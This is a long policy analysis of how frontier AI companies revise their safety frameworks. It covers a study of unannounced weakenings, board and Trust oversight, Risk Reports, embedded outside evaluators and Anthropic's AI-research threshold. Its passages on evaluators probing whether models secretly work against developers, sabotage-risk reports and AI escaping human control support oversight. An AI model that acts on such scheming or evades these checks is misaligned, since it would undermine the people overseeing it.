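Google DeepMind's framework has become vaguer about who is in charge. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute compares successive versions of the companies' frameworks and notes that Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Microsoft used to promise to discuss how to improve its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of what changed.

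California's Senate Bill 53 now requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. For each update, they must write a changelog stating how and why the framework changed and send the update to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, within five business days.

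These duties are useful, but under the California deadline a company could still adopt a weaker rule, release a model under it, and publish both the rule and its reasons four weeks later. Anthropic's promise to publish by the effective date is stricter. Zhu points out that neither set of rules requires a company to list each commitment it changed. A company could therefore justify a revision in general terms, such as making its rules more flexible, without mentioning that it had changed a promise of outside testing.

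### Measuring what companies leave out

Zhu set out to measure how much a reader could learn about a revision from the company's own description of it. The study uses 43 framework files from twelve companies, nine related documents, and the companies' changelogs, announcements and redlines (copies with every edit marked). Seven of the companies had published at least two labelled versions, for a total of nineteen revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions commitment by commitment, producing 710 rows of data.

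A commitment here is any statement of what the company must, will or may do. Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. Rewording that changes none of these doesn't count.

Zhu then gives each material change one of three labels. A change is announced if someone who read only the company's account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account refers to the commitment, or to a group of commitments that includes it, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. Zhu labels one Microsoft change partly announced because the company wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" without saying that its reviews would become less frequent.

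Zhu calculates two rates:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. They contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is therefore 252 ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

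| Revision | Material changes | Not clearly identified (strict) | Not identified at all (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 44 (56%) | 12 (15%) |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 58 (67%) | 27 (31%) |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 24 (57%) | 10 (24%) |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 24 (75%) | 13 (41%) |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 13 (48%) | 3 (11%) |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 54 (67%) | 34 (42%) |
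| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 18 (86%) | 13 (62%) |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 17 (71%) | 6 (25%) |

The strict rate of 64% measures how often a reader would have had to compare the two texts to find out what changed. In more than half of those cases the company at least pointed to the right area, so 64% is not the share of changes that companies hid.

Longer accounts of a revision did not do much better at identifying what had changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words and listed three separate items. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 did better in about 360 words, with six items. Across the eight revisions, companies that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

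xAI isn't in these rates because it published no accounts to compare with its texts. Its four revisions contained 88 material changes. In one of them, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a test called MASK, and substituted general criteria for acceptable risk. Adding all 88 changes to the strict count would raise it to 340 out of 480, or 71%. A company that explains nothing shouldn't look better than one that explains badly.

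Some companies have changed their frameworks without giving them a new version number. Zhu found nine such changes, most of which only fixed typos or links. But Meta deleted the words "match or" from a sentence on which models its framework covered, which apparently excluded models that only matched the leading ones.

### Whether the changes weaken the frameworks

Across twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. A change that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others counted as a weakening. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

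When companies changed a commitment, they usually made it less binding. This doesn't prove that the frameworks as a whole became weaker, because the companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's latest version. Counting commitments can't show whether a new reporting duty makes up for the loss of a limit on releases.

One of the clearest cases is a threshold that Google DeepMind revised in version 3.0 of its framework. It used to cover models that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development until progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new wording is only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, outsiders can no longer check a claim that progress has not accelerated enough, because the figure and the dates are gone. The company also dropped "can",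 so the threshold now seems to cover only models that somebody has already used this way.

OpenAI similarly weakened its commitment to outside testing. The first version of its framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The second version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and its twelve-item changelog does not include this change.

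Companies were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict test, they failed to identify 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) and 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). Zhu thinks this fits a theory from the sociology of organisations that organisations describe what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone meant to conceal anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be keen on the new parts.

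Under the lenient test, however, companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so there is little evidence that they were more likely to omit a weakening altogether. They were more likely to mention it vaguely, as Google DeepMind did with "sharpened". That is still a problem, since a vague description may reassure readers and keep them from looking further.

### How far to trust the numbers

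A version of Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Claude repeated the coding three times, and Zhu rechecked the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the existing label. Fresh copies of the model also coded those rows without seeing the earlier answers. No person other than Zhu coded anything independently.

The models' labels agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less well on whether the company had announced it. Two other Claude models checked a sample of 50 rows, and their agreement with Zhu's labels on this last question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the labels that differed were split between "announced" and "partly announced".

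The lenient rate depends heavily on these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is the safer figure to cite. However, the strict rate also depends on how finely the text is divided. It is 49% if each section of a framework counts as one unit and a section counts as announced when the company announced any change in it.

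Anthropic's models were used to judge the changes, and 165 of the 392 changes are Anthropic's own, so the judgments could be biased in the company's favor. The results don't look lenient towards Anthropic, but a few human coders could settle the question, and Zhu has published the materials they would need. Nobody has applied the same measure to other published policies, such as those of banks, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high.

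Even with these weaknesses, the study gives assessors reason to put the old and new texts side by side and list the commitments that changed before reading the company's explanation. Zhu proposes that the law require companies themselves to list every material change and its direction.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite under the legal test

Version 3.0 is Anthropic's biggest revision of the RSP, and the company easily passes the first part of the *Fox* test on the main change. It wrote in the policy itself that the new approach "represents a change from our previous RSP" and explained at length why it would no longer promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

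Anthropic was less open about many smaller changes. Of the 86 material changes Zhu found, Anthropic did not clearly identify 58, and it did not mention 27 of those even in general terms. For example, it dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its basic ones. It also stopped promising a full assessment whenever a model became notably more capable, which it had defined partly as a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It announced the new timetable for Risk Reports but did not mention dropping this trigger. It also weakened its commitments on security audits and moved them to a separate compliance document without telling readers where to find them.

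These omissions also matter for the second part of the test, because a company can't give reasons for a change it doesn't mention. Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise to pause, that a pause might let less careful rivals take the lead, is at least a serious one. It doesn't explain why the company stopped keeping a list, which takes little work and gives competitors no advantage. Anthropic may have thought that its Risk Reports would cover the same ground, which would be a good reason, but it didn't say so.

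Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for this one. A redline might not have helped, since almost every line of a complete rewrite would be marked. A table showing what happened to each old commitment would have been far more useful. The old version had fewer than a hundred commitments, so the table would not have taken long to make.

Under *Regents*, a revision should also be judged by whether its author considered keeping part of the old policy. Anthropic could have kept the narrower promise to hold back models whose existing safeguards fail. Karnofsky considers a different alternative in his essay, but the essay is a personal defence. A company should give its reasons for changing its policy in its own account, where its board has to stand behind them.

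### The dispute over reliance

The sharpest disagreement about version 3.0 concerns people who had counted on the old promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, have argued that people relied on Anthropic to keep it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is partly to blame, but he doesn't think that is a reason to keep a promise he considers a mistake.

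Anthropic can point out that it has always called the policy a "living document" and had a procedure for changing it. The 2024 exception for careless competitors also gave readers reason to doubt that the promise was unconditional.

But Anthropic did not draw much attention to the loosening. In 2023 it wrote "we commit to pause" if it could not meet its own safety requirements in time. In version 2.0 it said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", using temporary measures if necessary. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, where Anthropic described itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. That description is partly defensible, since the temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance. Still, a reader who trusted the changelog would have concluded that the central promise was intact.

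This is closer to *Regents* than to *Wages*. The e-cigarette makers in *Wages* were guessing how an agency would use its discretion, while people who relied on the RSP were relying on a published commitment. The words "living document" weaken their claim, just as the disclaimers in *Regents* weakened the young immigrants' claim, but Anthropic still ought to have weighed it.

The strength of the claim also varies from person to person. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise gave up other options and can't easily get them back, while a commentator who praised the policy in 2023 has lost little except some credibility. Lawmakers matter more. Williams and Freund note that frameworks like the RSP served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If legislators wrote lighter rules because the leading companies had already promised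 to stop at dangerous thresholds, they can't quickly add what they left out.

This doesn't mean Anthropic had to keep the promise forever. Agencies may disappoint people who relied on them, as long as they take the harm into account. Anthropic could have reduced that harm by publishing a draft a few months ahead, so that staff, customers and legislators had time to react. Instead, version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic released it. The company's rules allow this, and they would be better if they required a notice period for any revision that removes a commitment.

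### The smaller revisions since then

Each of the four revisions since February 2026 came with a redline and a short note.

| Version | Main changes | How Anthropic described them |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research; states that the company may pause when the policy does not require it | "Mostly clarificatory", with "some substantive changes" to the threshold |
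| 3.2 (29 April) | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside review | States each new power |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons | "To better track the threat model of concern" |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Narrows the research threshold and the circle of staff who see full Risk Reports; requires the company to disclose redactions | Five numbered items, most with reasons |

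Zhu traced version 3.1 in full to check redlines and found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline marked all five. Someone who read only the two written notes would have missed one change and learned of another without being told whether it strengthened or weakened the policy. Anthropic also described the changes differently in the two notes. On its website, it wrote that neither of its two main updates significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it conceded "some substantive changes".

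Even a good redline shows only which words changed, so readers still have to work out the effect. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In version 3.3, it covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist, for weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The harm can be smaller than before, but the model has to be more capable. Whether the threshold is easier or harder to reach depends on the model, and Anthropic's one-line note omits both changes.

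Anthropic explained the research threshold much better. In version 3.1, a model crossed it, roughly, if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress from what the company would expect without it. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed much.

Suppose, for example, that progress without AI would have slowed to 3 units a year, the fastest earlier rate was 5, and progress with AI's help is 7. Under version 3.1, the threshold would be 6, so the model would cross it. Under version 3.4, the threshold would be 10, and the model would fall well short. Anthropic acknowledged this in its changelog, writing that it would not count steady or slowing overall progress, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI, because it wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway acceleration.

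That is a clear statement of what changed and why, and it would meet the standard in *Fox*. But Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on this threshold, so making it harder to reach also postponed the point at which the company might have to stop.

The timing of a revision also matters, even when the company explains it well. In version 2.2 of its framework, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It published a redline, stated the direction of the change and gave reasons, mainly that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers it had in mind didn't depend much on theft. Later that month it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The reasons may be sound, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before having to meet it, and an assessor should want more evidence for a change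 made then.

Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic reported that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and readers can compare the result with the original promise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, including both revised thresholds, which helps readers keep track of small revisions that are easy to miss. The research threshold changed twice in five months, and the best way to see how far it has moved is to compare version 3.4 directly with version 3.0.

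## Who applies the framework and who can review the decision

Once an assessor knows which version of a framework was in force, the next step is to find out who applied it and who could have objected. The assessor can distinguish four powers: to see the evidence behind a decision, to comment on the decision privately or publicly, to delay a release, and to veto it.

Someone can have one of these powers without the others. An employee may know a great deal about a dangerous model but be unable to publish any of it. A board with the authority to stop a release may learn of the problem too late to do so.

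### A release at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, the company's own specialists assess a model's risks, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions based on their work. Anthropic does not have to write a new Risk Report for each release, but when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. The policy does not require Anthropic to show that analysis to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

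Risk Reports go through more steps. Specialists write a draft, colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks outsiders it trusts for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what the company will do next. They must promptly send the report, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust.

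So the board and the Trust can normally find out about a decision, but the policy guarantees that they will be told only after management has made it. Including the feedback is a good rule because it lets directors see whether management overrode staff objections. The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can, the officer's independence is open to the same doubt as that of the Board members in *Accardi*.

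The board and the Trust have more power over a Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role, because either can refuse to approve it. This is the only veto that version 3.4 gives the Trust over Anthropic's case for proceeding. Risk Reports cover models that Anthropic has already deployed, so the vote could take place after a launch. The policy does not say whether Anthropic would have to withdraw a model if the Trust refused approval.

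The Trust has other powers that are easier to use. It receives regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. Separately from the RSP, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to eventually elect a majority of the company's directors. This power gives managers a strong reason not to ignore the Trust, but using it would be a slow way to stop a particular release.

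### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly, since its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and its leadership makes the decisions. The group therefore has the advantage over the Trust of being informed and commenting before a decision is made, but its members work for the people they advise.

The Safety and Security Committee is above them and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Any board can overrule its managers, so the announcement matters mostly because the committee, the staff and the public now know that a delay is part of the committee's job. The committee still needs to hear about problems from someone other than the executives who want to launch.

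Responsibility for a release is much harder to trace at Google DeepMind. Its framework used to name the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council as bodies that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability. The framework now refers instead to an "appropriate governance function," and an outsider cannot tell who sits on it, whether its members also run the products, or whether it can stop a launch.

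This makes it impossible to show that the wrong person made a decision. Accardi could make that complaint because a regulation said that the Board should decide his case. But if Google DeepMind's product managers approved a release, they could say that they were the appropriate function.

Google, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, gave the outside evaluator METR access to its most capable internal models in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. METR published its findings and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

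### Reasons and redactions

Of the three companies, Anthropic has promised the most detailed record of its reasons, in the form of Risk Reports. In each report, Anthropic must explain how it chose which threats to study, what its tests found, which safeguards are in place and how well they work. For each threat, it must state how much risk remains and whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. It must also say whether the benefits justify the risks, and admit when it considers a risk significant in absolute terms, even if rivals pose the same risk.

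In each report, Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last one. If it started using a powerful new model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and say whether it still seems reasonable given what the company has learned since. Outsiders would otherwise have little chance of hearing about such decisions, but the people judging them in hindsight will often be the people who made them.

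At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete report, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal reasons, for public safety, or to protect intellectual property or privacy, and the policy's list of reasons is not exhaustive. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to justify each one briefly.

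Of the reasons Anthropic might give for withholding information, intellectual property needs the closest scrutiny. It covers details of how Anthropic builds and trains its models, which can be the best evidence of how fast the models are improving. A reader might accept Anthropic withholding the recipe for a toxin but still object if it withheld a chart of its own research speed.

### Reports from staff and the outside check on procedure

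Anthropic treats the employees who see the complete report as a check on the redactions, because they can object if the public version leaves out too much. Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. In March 2026 Anthropic announced an informal route for people who are unsure whether something counts as a violation.

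The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company did not substantiate, so management cannot keep a complaint from the directors simply by dismissing it. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it only "may" tell anyone else, including the public.

OpenAI's staff can report concerns through an anonymous telephone line that the company introduced in April 2024. According to OpenAI, its legal, compliance, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and company policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. The policy treats concerns about AI safety separately from misconduct, which makes sense because a release can be dangerous even if nobody broke a rule. Both companies' promises are separate from the legal protection that some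 whistleblowers have under statute.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in the RSP. The reviewer does not assess whether the decisions were right. American and English courts often review agencies in a similar way, and this approach suits a policy that now consists largely of procedures. A reviewer with access to the files could find out whether the board received each Risk Report promptly and whether complaints reached the right people, which nobody outside could otherwise check.

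Anthropic first promised these reviews in October 2024, so at least one should have taken place by now. As of 26 May 2026, its policy page listed no results. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish them, so the company could have commissioned a review, learned that it had broken several procedures, and not told the public, all without breaking its promise. Publishing even a one-page summary would fix this and take very little effort.

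### When Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers

Anthropic says it will work toward regular outside review of its Risk Reports but does not commit to achieving it. A full review is required only if a report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and is significantly redacted, meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

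Anthropic decides whether the first condition applies. The second applies if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust thinks it does. The RSP's table of planned safeguards seems broader, since it lists external review for models above the research threshold without mentioning redactions. But the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so it is safer to rely on the narrower rule.

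The Trust can request a review even when the two conditions are not met. Anthropic must then arrange one, though it may be private. This makes the Trust's power more important than the compulsory rule. Before April 2026, a report on a model below the research threshold did not require outside review, however much Anthropic redacted. Now it does if the Trust requests one.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the report, redacted only where the law requires it or where Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. They comment on its evidence and reasoning, recommend ways to reduce risk, and say whether the public redactions are reasonable. They must keep confidential information private but may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

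Reviewers can read the report and comment on it, but they currently cannot delay a decision. Anthropic sends them the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

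### What embedded assessors can see and publish

In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI brought outsiders into their offices instead of only asking them to read reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its public release, and those tests could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and habits, which outsiders cannot learn about by testing the finished model.

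Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require redactions. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

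METR's terms had been much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could block its publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers had to consider that a harsher review might never have appeared.

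OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

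| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as staff see them | Its risk assessments | Non-public information, but METR may say whether its findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff who can give context | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
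| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, some internal tests and safety documents | One report, on released models only | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings as work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

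None of these assessors can delay a release, but OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publishing.

The restriction on Transluce is the most serious. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will have six weeks of access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about internal models. If an internal model were the most deceptive, Transluce could not report that publicly. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes about access and redactions.

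Apollo Research has more time and fewer limits, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. However, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo has to find the logs or get OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing that. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

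Critics compared these arrangements with the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

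The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But it has more access than most outsiders had a year earlier. It will also report which of its requests for further access OpenAI refused, and those refusals may be among the most informative parts of its report.

### Whether a reviewer without a veto is a check

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back.

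The last point is hard to dispute. A bank supervisor works for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank cannot ask it to leave. METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's reports. That answers part of the complaint, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

The usual reply is that a candid public report can change what a company does even if nobody has to obey it. There is some evidence for this in METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR published two versions in May 2026, the second anticipating changes by Anthropic to the public text. METR's criticism seems to have led Anthropic to describe a risk better. METR could comment on more than the public report because it had also received five passages that the public could not see, a draft internal review, and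 answers to more than two dozen questions.

Improving the wording matters less than changing a decision, though, and no outside reviewer's report has clearly stopped or delayed a release yet. The reports seem to have had more influence on people outside the companies. After METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, NPR found that the report had raised concern in the field and that some people were calling for new regulation. Reviewers without a veto can still inform legislators, who could pass a law creating one.

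The reply also depends on readers getting enough evidence to act on. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence contained.

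Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that other experts need to see the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict. Accountants can verify a company's books because they agree on how to do it, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also do not make claims about this that anyone could clearly prove false. An evaluator's verdict is therefore a judgement that other experts might not share, and they can't challenge it or develop better methods if they can't see the evidence.

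Cotra's argument also counts against giving today's evaluators a veto. A veto would let a team of six people using immature tests decide whether a company could sell its main product, and it would give the company a strong incentive to choose timid evaluators and show them less. The power to delay a release briefly would be more proportionate. For example, a company could promise not to release a model above a certain threshold until its reviewers have had two weeks to study the safety case and send comments to the board.

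Comments are most likely to change a decision when they reach someone who can act on them. The most promising term in OpenAI's agreements is therefore the one that sends Transluce's complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release and will not depend on executives for its information. Anthropic could do the same by giving the Trust a reviewer's complete findings before the chief executive approves a Risk Report.

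Anthropic writes in its RSP that, in the longer run, the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. The embedded evaluators are an early and partial version of this arrangement.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

A reviewer who is free to say anything may still hold back if the company controls its income. For reviews under the RSP, Anthropic bars organisations that have a financial interest in it. It also bars individual reviewers, and their superiors, who have a financial interest or who are related to, dating or living with anyone at Anthropic. The rule on revenue is looser. It warns against teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could qualify. Anthropic's October announcement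 is stricter, at least in principle, because it says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire is a harder case because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a press report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it should count more as help for the company than as a check on it.

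Reviewers' social ties to AI companies are harder to regulate than financial ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. But the field is small, so a rule that excluded everyone with friends at Anthropic or OpenAI might exclude most people who understand the models. Disclosure is a reasonable minimum for now, and a company could reduce the risk of bias by using several reviewers from different social circles.

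Even an unpaid reviewer with no personal ties to the company usually wants to be invited back. Transluce hopes for broader access to OpenAI in early 2027, but the details aren't settled. OpenAI also has to approve the individual Transluce staff who take part. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it rejected someone for being too critical.

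The Trust's right to approve Anthropic's reviewers helps with this, but Anthropic still draws up the list. It would help more if the Trust could propose names and reviewers had fixed terms that management could not cut short. An AI company could also promise not to end an evaluator's access early without the Trust's consent and a published reason, which would be a modest version of the rule that protected the Watergate prosecutor from dismissal.

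## Comparing companies' decisions with their frameworks

Once an assessor knows what a framework says and who applies it, they can compare the company's decisions with the text. This works best one decision at a time, in five steps.

1. Find the version in force on the day. The one on the company's website may be newer than the decision.
2. Quote the clause, including its footnotes and definitions. People who paraphrase a soft commitment tend to make it sound firmer.
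3. Date the decision. Companies often announce a decision some time after making it, and reasons count for more if the company gave them at the time.
4. Gather the evidence, noting which parts come only from the company.
5. Classify the result.

| Result | What the assessor has to show |
|---|---|
| Followed | The company did what the clause required |
| Departed from with reasons | The company did something else, said so at the time and gave a reason specific to the case |
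| Breached | The company did something else and gave no adequate reason at the time |
| Impossible to tell | The wording or the evidence fits more than one of these |

One decision may need several labels, because a company can be right that it has crossed a threshold and then fail to do what the threshold requires.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a good case to study because the company applied it repeatedly in 2026 and outsiders checked the results. Anthropic worries that if AI starts to improve AI, every other danger in its policy could arrive very quickly.

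Version 3.4 of the RSP gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI's overall capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

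A footnote explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one. If a company uses three times as much computing power in a normal year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

This is a much higher bar than doubling what researchers produce. Part of the reason, according to METR researcher Thomas Kwa, is that if half of a research project is coding and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding would only double the output. More output also doesn't guarantee proportionally better models. Readers could take version 3.0 to mean either kind of doubling, but Anthropic clarified which one it meant in version 3.1.

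The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before the evidence is complete, which is sensible because test scores show an acceleration only after it has begun. But the policy does not specify how far ahead Anthropic should look or how confident it must be. A company that expected a doubling within three months and one that expected it within three years could both say they had met the threshold.

### The findings of February and August 2026

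On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research. Under version 2.2 of its framework, which was still in force, the test was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic conceded that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

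That admission is awkward because version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model had not crossed a threshold. It is impossible to tell whether Anthropic did so. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the answer mattered less than it might have.

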